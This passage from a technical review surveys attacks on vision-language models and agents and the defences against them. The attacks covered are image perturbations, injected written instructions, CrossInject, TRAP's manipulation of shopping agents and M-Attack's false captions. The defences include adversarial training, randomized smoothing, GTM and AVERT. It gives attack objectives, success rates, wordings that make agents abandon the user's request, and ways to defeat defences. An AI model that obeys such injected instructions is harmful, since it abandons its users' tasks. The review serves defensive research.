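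Cherep and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by having an image model even out irrelevant differences, such as lighting, before the agents' models chose between the pictures. Three passes reduced the preference for the optimised pictures but did not remove it. The models that made the choices also changed their answers more often when the pictures were reordered.

The agents made all these choices from pictures, with a general request to pick the better option. Agents with more specific requests may be harder to sway. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), company-hosted models chose products from pictures of shop shelves. When only one product met the shopper's stated need, they found it on 90% to 96% of shelves. Without such a need, packaging affected their choices. Their preferences from the photographed shelves agreed only moderately with their preferences from a text list (0.56 to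 0.60), but barely changed when the viewpoint or prompt wording changed (correlations near 1). Prices also had little effect on the choices of models without a budget, although the models could read them.

Incidental features of the display also had large effects. Labelling a product with the letter A multiplied the odds that a model chose it by 2.3 to 8.8, compared with an average letter in the same position. That would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 49%. Researchers who didn't shuffle positions and labels could easily mistake such a bias for the effect of a picture.

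### Advertising or attack

Sellers have always tried to make their goods look attractive, and a better photograph is not an attack just because a machine processes it. But a broad definition of semantic injection covers both a flattering photograph and a TRAP edit, since each adds meaning to change a decision. Technique does not distinguish them either, because advertisers also test many versions of an image and keep the most effective.

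A better test is whether the picture is truthful. Photographing a house at twilight changes its presentation, but adding furniture that a hotel does not own gives the agent false information about the room. Cherep and colleagues required their edits to preserve the underlying item but allowed changes to minor amenities, and they acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance can be unclear. An agent that prefers the hotel with better furniture is choosing sensibly based on false evidence, and the same picture would mislead a human guest.

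A change that sways the agent but means nothing to a person is easier to classify. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration An Attack on Computer Use Agents* describes an inconspicuous computed patch that attracts a model's attention and steers its choice in an online shop. The patch gives the buyer no information about the product, true or false, so the usual defence of advertising does not apply. TRAP is harder to classify because it can suggest quality that a product lacks, as a retouched photograph does, but also selects pictures for their effect on a particular agent. An experiment that gave people the same choices as the agents would show how much of that effect is specific to machines.

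Even honest persuasion may have different consequences when agents do the shopping, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and respond to a picture in the same way, while human buyers differ in taste. Cherep and colleagues point out that a small preference could spread quickly across a market, and that sellers could discover it through ordinary competition without intending to manipulate anyone.

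### CrossInject and the picture of an instruction

TRAP changes which of several permitted options an agent chooses, whereas CrossInject is designed to make an agent abandon its task. CrossInject, described by Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, combines an image perturbation with readable instructions.

The attacker starts with a written instruction, such as a request to polish a text, and rewrites it as a scene, in this case a person polishing a text in an empty room. Stable Diffusion generates a picture $x_t$ of the scene. The attacker then perturbs the photograph $x$ that the agent will receive so that its embedding resembles that of the generated scene. With $K$ public vision encoders $f_k$ as surrogates, the problem is

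$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \frac{f_k(x+\delta)}{\|f_k(x+\delta)\|} - \frac{f_k(x_t)}{\|f_k(x_t)\|} \right\|.$$

Reducing this distance raises the cosine similarity of the two pictures' embeddings. Wang and colleagues used four encoders and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255.

Besides editing the picture, the attacker puts the written instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads, and adds a computed string to the user's command. That last step assumes a lot of access, because an outsider who can only supply a photograph or a document cannot edit what the user types.

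Wang and colleagues tested two agents, one that wrote recipes from photographs of ingredients and one that wrote poems about landscapes. They ran each agent on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. The goal of the attack was to make the agents do an unrelated task, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The success rates for this task when the instruction was in a local document show how much each part of the attack contributed.

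| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Written instruction alone | 49% |
| CrossInject without the altered picture | 72% |
| CrossInject with random noise in the picture | 71% |
| CrossInject without the computed string | 71% |
| Full CrossInject | 90% |

*Averages over the two agents and two models, calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues.*

Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the pixel changes mattered. The altered picture raised success by 18 points when the string was present and by about 22 when it was not, so the picture and the string seem to contribute independently. Aligning the photograph with the instruction's text, rather than with a generated picture of it, gave a 79% success rate, which supports using the image generator.

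The sentiment task also favoured the attack. When the attack asked the agents to edit a text, the full method succeeded in 44% of cases on average, compared with 35% for the written instruction alone. An older attack that used only a perturbed image never succeeded on either task. Wang and colleagues did not test their own perturbed image without a written instruction, so their results show that such an image can strengthen an instruction but do not show whether it can replace one.

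Two simple countermeasures had little effect in the sentiment test. Blurring the picture lowered the attack's success rate by about three points on average, and reminding the agent of its proper role lowered it by about seven.

The researchers also tried CrossInject on a small vehicle whose standing instructions told it to obey traffic rules. A stop sign blocked the road ahead, and the vehicle was supposed to turn. A direct user command to drive on succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. When the researchers added the computed string and a patch shaped to fit the stop sign, the command succeeded in 9 of 10. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Because they added the string and the patch together, the test does not show how much the patch contributed.

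## Perturbation and semantic injection compared

The two main parts of CrossInject, a perturbed photograph and a written instruction, work for different reasons. A perturbation exploits a flaw in how a model represents pixels, which lets changes that mean nothing to a person move the picture's embedding a long way. Semantic injection exploits the model's ability to understand content. The sorting robot reads a note correctly, and a shopping agent rightly recognises that a backpack looks expensive, but both give that content too much influence. Developers could in principle remove the flaw in pixel representation without making the agent less useful, but a robot that couldn't read would be worse at many jobs.

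| | Perturbation | Semantic injection |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually the weights of the target or of similar public models, and control over pixels | A place to put text or a picture; the strongest versions also need many queries to the target |
| Visibility to people | Low for faint changes to image files, high for printed patches | Visible but often ordinary-looking; web pages can hide text completely |
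| Survival in the physical world | Poor for faint changes, better for large patches in the right place | Good for text that the camera can resolve; largely untested for image edits |
| Transfer to other models | Often good for a false caption, poor for an exact command | Moderate for an exact command, good for general improvements to a picture |

*Typical differences between the two kinds of attack.*

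Which kind of attack needs less access to the target depends on the specific attack. Semantic injection can require only a handwritten note left on the sorting table, but CHAI and Repeat-After-Me reach their highest success rates by querying the target many times. An attacker who perturbs a picture using public encoders never has to query the target, and doesn't need to know the user's request if the goal is only to make the target describe the picture falsely.

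### Both attacks on the same models

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested both kinds of attack on agents that turn a picture and a user's request into a plan, such as a list of photo-editing steps. The attacker's instruction conflicted with the request and took the form of visible text or noise. An attack counted as successful if the plan was closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's.

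The researchers computed the noise on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, with full access to its weights and standing instructions. For misleading goals, such as an unsafe edit, the noise succeeded in 94% of cases on that model, compared with 3% for random noise. The same noise succeeded in 3% of cases on InternVL3-8B and 1% on GPT-4o. Versions designed to survive image compression succeeded in 12% and 14% of cases on InternVL3, but never worked on GPT-4o.

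Written instructions showed the opposite pattern. On a photo-editing agent built on GPT-4o, plain text in a corner of the picture succeeded in 8% of cases. The best wording, which dismissed the user's request and presented it as complete, succeeded 29% of the time on average. Adding a warning and a symbol to this wording cut its success rate to 5%, perhaps because the message became too long. On Qwen2.5-VL, every wording succeeded less than 6% of the time.

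Qwen2.5-VL may have read the text but not followed it, since most of the seven models in the study could transcribe such text when asked. Not following the text is not necessarily a sign of security. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text in one set of tests, but it also followed only 4% of the helpful text, such as notices about copyright.

The meaning of the instruction mattered much more for written text than for noise. With the best misleading wording, GPT-4o switched to an unrelated task in 51% of cases but made a different edit in only 9%. The same kind of wording made it follow helpful notices in 53% of cases. On Qwen2.5-VL, noise succeeded about equally often for misleading goals (94%) and helpful ones (98%). These similar rates are consistent with noise bypassing the model's evaluation of whether an instruction is reasonable.

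Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, also found that perturbations beat written text on open models. Their method, CrossMPI, perturbs a picture so that the model answers the attacker's question instead of the user's, for example by naming an animal of the attacker's choice. It succeeded in 66% of cases on average, and the target was always a different model from the one used to compute the perturbation. Written instructions in the picture succeeded in less than 2% of cases. However, the lettering changed the pictures very little, and five of the six target models date from 2023.

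### Why an exact command rarely transfers

Chen and colleagues tested perturbations on a harder goal when they compared them with Repeat-After-Me, their method of dictating the start of a model's reply. The attack had to make the model issue an exact tool call or disclose a particular private detail. The researchers tried three attacks that compute pixel changes using models other than the target. The CLIP attack that Wu and colleagues had used on shopping agents never succeeded on any of the six target models, even with no limit on the size of the change. CoTTA, which aligns the picture's embedding with both a written and a visual version of the instruction, produced the tool call in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it succeeded at most 1% of the time in every other test on a commercial model.

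Both of these methods rely on encoders that accept only small images, which could explain their failure on detailed documents. To check this, Chen and colleagues built a third attack, using three small open VLMs that accept larger images as surrogates. This attack directly raised the probability of the target output, again with no limit on the pixel changes. It never succeeded, even on larger models from the same families as the surrogates.

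Written injections transferred better. Texts optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The length of the output is part of the explanation. Because a model writes token by token, the probability of an exact output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that a tool call has 30 tokens, and that a perturbation gives each of them a probability of 99% on the surrogate and 90% on the target. The complete call then appears with probability

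$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74 \quad\text{on the surrogate, but}\quad 0.90^{30} \approx 0.04 \quad\text{on the target.}$$

One wrong character in the function's name can make the call fail. A false caption is much easier to induce because the attacker can accept any of many sentences, and the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because written injections have to make the model produce the same string. A written injection displays that string in the image, so any model that reads well can copy it. A perturbation has to make every token likely through features of the surrogate model that the target model may not share, while the user's request makes a different answer more likely.

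### False captions on commercial models

Perturbations transfer much better when the goal is a false description. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that three public CLIP encoders represented them like a chosen target picture. Their method, M-Attack, repeatedly takes a random crop of the altered picture and makes its embedding more like that of the target or a crop of the target. This puts details of the target into many parts of the altered picture. With changes of at most 16 brightness steps out of 255, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5.

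An attack counted as a success if a language model rated the descriptions of the altered and target pictures as sufficiently similar. The researchers also listed several keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched all of them in only 13% of cases.

Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) that M-Attack wastes much of its computation because the gradients from two successive crops point in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlap heavily. This happens because a small shift changes which pixels fall into each of the encoder's patches. Their improved version averages the gradients from several crops at every step and aligns the picture with a few others that resemble the target. They tested it on much newer models.

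| Model | Similar description | Over half of the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, with 100 pairs of pictures.*

A lenient judge is unlikely to explain these rates, because an older attack scored at most 3% on the same models by the first measure. The last two columns are based on the same answers, so the large drop between them comes entirely from the stricter definition of success. Requiring an exact tool call is stricter still.

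A company's newer models are not always harder to attack. The original M-Attack succeeded in 29% of cases on Claude 3.5 but 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, while its success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. Success also depends on the size of the perturbation. When Zhao and colleagues limited changes to four brightness steps, no attack succeeded in more than 20% of cases on the GPT-6 models.

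Reasoning seems to offer little protection. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images, gave a description similar to the target in 98% of cases. It sometimes detected suspicious marks but still described the false content.

Other work supports this, though it gives less evidence of how often such attacks succeed. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from ordinary chat interfaces, including a perturbed picture of a panda that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 described as a dog. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on ordinary image classifiers and asked two VLMs to label each picture with one word. The label changed for 52 of 100 pictures on Qwen and 50 on ChatGLM. Any different word counted as a success, so these figures may include synonyms.

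In all of these tests, the model only had to describe or label the picture. Agents usually have other information besides the altered image, which probably helps to explain why Wu and colleagues' attack through CLIP succeeded in at most 19% of web tasks on GPT-4o. A false caption is therefore most dangerous when the agent has no other information about the item.

### Why image jailbreaks stay on one model

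Another large study found almost no transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed images designed to make a VLM answer harmful requests. Across more than 40 open VLMs, the images always worked on the VLM they were computed on but hardly ever on another. Transfer was no better when the two VLMs shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when one image was computed on eight VLMs at once. The images also failed to transfer whether or not the language model had received safety training, so a stronger tendency to refuse can't be the main reason for the failure.

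The images did transfer between some near-copies of a model. When VLMs started from identical components and differed only in some additional training data, an image made on one raised another's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the attacked model. Images made using eight near-copies as surrogates worked almost as well on most of the remaining ones. But an image had no effect on a VLM built from the same components with an extra stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable image jailbreaks does not prove that none exist.

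M-Attack only has to make one picture resemble another in the model's representation. The jailbreak images in this study have to change how the model responds to many different requests, which an ordinary photograph does not do.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple example to explain why some attacks stay on one model. Suppose a network computes its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same outputs, but from a rotated version of that representation. Any change to the input $x$ affects both networks equally. But if the attacker shifts the first network's representation in the most harmful direction and applies the same shift to the second, the harm to the second, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is

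$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $Q$ is the rotation and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 dimensions this is only about 1%, and half the time the shift helps the second network instead of harming it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture, although it is an input, acts on the language model like a shift in its representation, because each VLM's projection module converts image embeddings in its own way. On this account, the example above does not predict that image attacks transfer. No two of the VLMs they compared represented the same pictures similarly after projection. When they optimised the projected vectors directly, leaving out the encoder and the projection, the resulting jailbreaks did transfer. Written jailbreaks,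 which every model receives in the same form, succeeded in up to 100% of cases on some VLMs they were not made for, but failed completely on others.

This account can also explain why false captions transfer. During training, every projection module learns to convert the embedding of a dog into something that its language model treats as a dog. If a perturbation makes a panda's embedding resemble a dog's in many encoders, the rest of each VLM can work normally and still produce the false caption. A perturbation computed to produce particular output words has no comparable mechanism shared across models.

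The CrossMPI experiments support this explanation. Noise that only raised the probability of the wanted words on one model, the surrogate, succeeded in about 15% of cases on other models. CrossMPI also makes the surrogate's middle layers respond as they would to the attacker's own picture and question, and it succeeded in 66% of cases on average. But that average uses the best surrogate for each target, which an attacker might not know in advance. It also partly reflects similarity between the models, since MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and BLIVA all build on the image components of BLIP-2, another of the targets. On Qwen2.5-VL, CrossMPI succeeded in only 13% to 29% of cases, even though the surrogate was an earlier model from the same family.

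### Where the line blurs

Some perturbations carry a kind of meaning. ADVEDM changes pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the model perceives a coherent false scene, such as a road without a truck. M-Attack puts details of another picture into the perturbation. Li and colleagues found that failed perturbations from older methods lacked such details and were spread almost evenly over the picture. They also found that models often described the altered pictures as blurry or abstract. Perturbations may therefore transfer better when they contain content that many models recognise.

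TRAP has features of both kinds of attack. It moves a picture's embedding in a chosen direction, much as a perturbation does, but produces a redrawn picture whose appeal a person might also notice. CrossInject's noise imitates a picture of a written instruction. In their CrossMPI experiments, where the attacker needed only a short answer, Yang and colleagues tested this noise without the written instruction, and it succeeded in 41% of cases on average. Such noise can therefore sometimes replace a written instruction, at least on open models and for simple goals.

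One way to classify a doubtful case is to keep the content and change the pixels, for example by writing the same words in different lettering or photographing the same scene again. If the attack still works, the content is responsible; otherwise, the attack depended on the particular pixels. ADVEDM's attack would stop working because a new photograph would show the truck again. The results for CHAI's signs are mixed, since plain colours hardly weakened them in the tracking task but greatly weakened them in the landing task. Testing TRAP would require a second picture with the same attractive features, and might show that the attack depends partly on its exact pixels.

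The distinction still helps predict what will make an attack more or less effective. If Burbano and colleagues are right, models that read better are more vulnerable to signs, but there is no reason to expect them to be more vulnerable to perturbations. Compressing a picture may destroy faint noise but leave a sign legible. The distinction also affects how to investigate an incident. An investigator can find a readable instruction in a saved screenshot, but might have to compare a perturbed photograph with the original to discover anything wrong. Developers may need separate protection against each kind of attack, so the defence Chang and colleagues propose combines a judgement about the text in a picture with a statistical method against noise.

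## Defences against perturbations

The most direct defence against perturbations is to train the vision encoder so that tiny pixel changes don't move an image's embedding far. Other defences don't change the weights. They alter each incoming image or look for traces of an attack inside the model.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. For each training image, the developer searches for the change that does the most damage to the current model, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output for the altered image. In symbols, the problem has two levels:

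$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,P,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, P,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct output and $L$ for the size of the model's error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. New weights have new weak points, so the developer has to repeat the attack at every training step. With three attack steps per image, training takes about four passes through the model where ordinary training takes one. The search can also miss harmful changes, so the finished model comes with no guarantee.

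Many defences train only the encoder. *Robust CLIP*'s method, FARE, trains CLIP's encoder to give an altered picture almost the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean version. A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM without changing anything else. In June 2026 Malik and colleagues argued that staying so close to CLIP's original embeddings limits the protection. They took encoders already adversarially trained on huge collections of image-text pairs and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them.

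The caption results are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote. Undefended LLaVA scored about 100 on clean images, but the scores are not percentages. The attacker had the model's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
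|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on image-text pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

*Average CIDEr scores and question-answering accuracy in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, under their strongest attack.*

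The study's headline gains for the third row, 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy, are relative to FARE. The gains over undefended CLIP are larger, at about 40 and 26 points. The attack still halved the protected model's accuracy on questions. On questions about text in pictures, which resemble an agent's tasks on a screen, accuracy fell from 39% to 16%.

Malik and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on images together with text. An encoder adversarially trained only on labelled photographs scored 7 on captions under attack, less than FARE, but it was also smaller and had seen far less data, so its low score is weak evidence about the role of text. Two versions of a larger encoder make a better comparison. The one trained only on image-text pairs scored 44, and the one with a further round of training on labelled photographs scored 33.

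Adversarial training made LLaVA worse when its encoder was ordinary CLIP. On clean images, the caption score dropped from 100 to 55 and question accuracy from 55% to 37%, and both scores were zero under the strongest attack. Training updated only the projection and the language model, while the encoder stayed frozen. An attacker can move a fragile encoder's embeddings almost anywhere, so the language model probably had to find answers in embeddings that no longer contained them. The result suggests that a developer should make the encoder robust first, and it isn't evidence against adversarial training of the encoder itself.

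These are white-box results. When Malik and colleagues perturbed images using ordinary CLIP, the caption score of a LLaVA model with a robust encoder stayed within a point of its clean value. An outsider who uses public CLIP encoders as surrogates might therefore achieve little against such a model. But the robust encoders are also public, so an attacker who suspects the model uses one can download it.

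### Random noise at run time

Another defence, which takes less computation, adds random noise to every image before the model receives it. This would be useless in the linear example of the sorting robot, because random changes to the pixels largely cancel out. Noise can help with real networks because they are linear only over short distances. The attacker's search ends at a precise combination of pixel values where the embedding is badly wrong, and a random step away from that combination tends to undo part of the error.

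Malik and colleagues found that, on ordinary CLIP, noise moved the embeddings of attacked pictures much further than those of clean ones, and mostly towards the embeddings of the clean originals. The cosine similarity between the attacked and original embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With their robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could improve it only slightly. On LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, noise raised performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models, and reduced performance on clean images only slightly.

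How well adding noise works depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who expects noise but can't predict its exact values can search for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws, as designers of printed patches do for changing light and angles. Malik and colleagues included this averaging in their attack, and noise still helped considerably, but they acknowledge that it does not protect against an attacker who fully knows the defence. They call noise a black-box defence, although their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only the details of how the image is processed at run time. Warning an undefended model in its prompt that the image might contain a perturbation helped very little.

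DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model remove it, in effect redrawing the picture. This destroys most perturbations, but it also destroys small print. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a VLM asked to add up the prices of two bottles of wine. It gave the correct answer, $249.98, from the original picture and $233.98 from the redrawn one. A shopping agent with this defence might resist a seller's perturbation and still misread the price.

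### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the standard form of this method, randomized smoothing, in 2019. For the sorting robot, the developer would run the model on many copies of the photograph, each with different Gaussian noise, and use the basket that the model chooses most often. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most frequent choice and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change to the photograph can then alter the robot's choice if its length $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ is less than

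$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The guarantee holds because a perturbation only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by more than a known amount. This is true for any model and any attacker, including one who knows about the defence.

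Suppose that $\sigma = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and that the model chooses the blue basket for at least 90% of the noisy copies. The runner-up then gets at most 10%, and

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32.$$

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who stays within this radius could change a single colour value by 81 brightness steps, or every colour value by about a fifth of a step. Changing every value by four steps gives a perturbation of length about 6.1, 19 times the radius. The developer can raise $\sigma$ to enlarge the radius, but heavier noise also hides the fruit, which lowers $p_A$.

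A printed sign changes the image by far more than any such radius. If the sign covers 5% of the image and changes the values there by half the brightness range on average, the change has a length of at least 43. A certified radius large enough to include that change would also be undesirable, because the robot would have to make the same choice whatever was written on a sign of that size.

Smoothing guarantees only that small changes to a given photograph won't alter the model's decision, so it can certify the choice an attacker wants. If the photograph already contains the attacker's note, and the model reads it and chooses the red basket in nearly every noisy copy, the certificate covers the red basket. The guarantee also applies only to choices from a fixed list, so a developer would first have to reduce a free-form plan to such a choice.

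### Masking the parts of an image that an attack needs

Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied perturbations that make a VLM output text chosen by the attacker, which they call visual prompt injection. They first tested which parts of an attacked picture the attack depends on. The model's projection module outputs a sequence of vectors, or image tokens, each corresponding mainly to one area of the picture. The researchers replaced a short stretch of this sequence with zeros and repeated the test at different positions along it. The attack still worked at most positions but failed at a few.

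Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find these critical tokens without knowing whether an attack is present. It gives the $j$-th image token $e_j$ the score

$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h\|_2\big\|_2,$$

where $h$ is the internal vector from which the model generates the first word of its answer. The score shows how strongly a small change in that token would affect the size of $h$. GTM sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the rest.

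A simpler score would use the probability of the first word. That can fail when the attacker's text starts like an ordinary answer, for example with "I", because the first word is then little help in detecting the attack. GTM's score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one test with matching first words, 25% of attacks got past GTM's score and 31% got past the simpler one. When the first words differed, about 1% got past each. An attacker who can choose the wording can therefore easily improve the odds by starting the text like an ordinary answer.

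Zhang, Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that their score ranks the tokens in the same order as the attacker's full objective. But the proof assumes that $h$ points in the direction that drives the rest of the attacker's text, which is a large part of what it would need to show.

GTM worked well against attackers who did not know about it. An attack called VMA succeeded in 91% to almost 100% of cases on three undefended models and in 0% to 1.6% with GTM. The defence made Qwen2-VL slightly less capable. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on tiny details in large pictures fell from 68% to 62%.

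The researchers then used jailbreak images to attack GTM with full knowledge of how it works. One strategy spread the attack over more tokens. Another applied GTM's masking at every step of the search, so that the perturbation had to work without the masked tokens. This second strategy raised the success rate from 1% to 19% with changes of up to 32 brightness steps, and from 0% to 32% with changes of up to 64, about half the 68% on the undefended model. A third strategy, which used a smooth approximation of the masking, never produced a working attack, but its search was unstable, so the failure is weak evidence of security.

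### Removing an attack only when the answer depends on it

GTM masks part of every picture, including harmless ones. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is designed to intervene only when the answer looks suspicious.

AVERT works on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pass information between tokens. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each computing a weighted average of "value" vectors from the image and text tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that perturbations tend to push the value vectors of all image tokens in the same direction. Removing that direction stopped 90% of attacks of one type and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%.

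The defender doesn't have the clean picture and has to estimate the unusual directions. AVERT compares each head's outputs with averages from 273 clean images and looks for directions $u$ with a large ratio

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top C(x)\, u}{u^\top B\, u},$$

where $C(x)$ describes how strongly the current input activates each direction and $B$ does the same for clean images. It combines the most unusual directions with the overall shift from the clean average. It can then remove them from the image tokens while leaving the text tokens unchanged.

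These directions also carry legitimate information, so AVERT lets the model answer with them intact, then applies two tests. One checks whether the answer becomes much less likely when the unusual directions are removed. The other checks whether the answer remains likely when an unrelated question, such as a simple sum, replaces the user's. If either result crosses a threshold, the model answers again without the unusual directions. On AVERT's development data, the tests flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers.

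| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance kept | User's question answered under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–90% | 100% | 1% | 1.0 |
| DiffPure | 0% | 68–89% | 76% | 6.8 |
| GTM | 0.1–1.8% | 80–95% | 63% | 1.2 |
| AVERT | 0.1–0.6% | 96–99% | 64% | 2.1 |

*Results of Nguyen and colleagues on four open models, against attackers who did not know about the defence. The fourth column is an average over the models, and running times on Qwen2-VL are relative to no defence.*

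The fourth column shows that blocking the attacker's text does not always give the user a useful answer. With AVERT, about a third of the attacked pictures still led to an answer that did not serve the user, such as a description of a dog that wasn't in the picture. DiffPure did better on this measure because it often restored something close to the clean image.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested AVERT against an attacker with full knowledge of it. When they optimised perturbations to survive the removal of the unusual directions, 23% to 26% succeeded on Qwen2-VL, compared with 75% to 84% without a defence. When the perturbations also had to pass both tests, at most 15% succeeded. The researchers argue that evading the tests weakens the attack, since these perturbations rarely worked even on the undefended model. That may be right, but a poor search for perturbations would give the same result.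 The experiment used only 12 general images and 48 made for a single question.

GTM and AVERT need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model cannot add either one, although the model's developer could.

### From single answers to agents and robots

Most of this evidence comes from captions and answers to questions. Malik and colleagues tested only these, jailbreaks and false descriptions, and the experiments on GTM and AVERT scored a model's reply to one request about one picture. In the GTM and AVERT test that most resembled an attack on a software agent, the perturbation made the model add a tool call to its answer, such as one to delete all e-mails. AVERT cut the success rate of this attack from 61–88% to at most 0.4%, but none of these experiments had an agent carry out a task.

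Small error rates matter more over a long task. If AVERT flags 5% of clean answers and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. After a false alarm, the agent has to answer again with less information from the screen, though its second answer may still be correct.

Experiments on robots provide more direct evidence. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced patches that distort a VLA's image embeddings, and a defence against them. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to test adversarial training of the vision encoder against these patches. They attacked both of the robot's cameras at once, then computed new patches for each defended robot.

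| Vision encoder | Goal tasks, original patches | Goal tasks, new patches | Long tasks, original patches | Long tasks, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Adversarially trained on the same tasks | 96% | 85% | 85% | 44% |
| Protected with training from other tasks | 95% | 81% | 79% | 47% |

*Share of tasks that the robot completed in the experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Without patches, the undefended robot completed 97% of the goal tasks and 93% of the long ones.*

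The defence appears to give almost complete protection against the original patches on the goal tasks, but much of that protection depended on the attacker targeting the old encoder. The results with the new patches show this most clearly on the long tasks, where the robot failed more than half the time.

The last row shows that a developer can reuse the protection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues took the change that adversarial training made to an encoder's weights and added it to the encoder of a robot trained for other tasks. A simple average of the changes from two groups of tasks worked less well than the better of the two alone, because the two changes pointed in almost unrelated directions and averaging made the combined change smaller. Scaling the average up by a factor of about 1.35 made it work better than either change alone.

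Training against one attack may give little protection from another. Training the original OpenVLA against Xu and colleagues' patches raised its success on the goal tasks from 0% to 60% against those patches, but only to 3% against patches made by a different method. A second training method, SARF, reached 75% and 73% respectively. The reusable defence raised average success from 20% to 46% in tests using a real robot arm and printed patches.

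A robot can also check its camera images against its joint sensors, which measure where its arm is. A picture can't change these sensors' readings. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use the joint positions, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. Their program then finds the areas whose embeddings resemble the robot and measures how far they lie from the expected place. It treats a large distance as a sign of an attack and masks the areas that contribute most to that distance.

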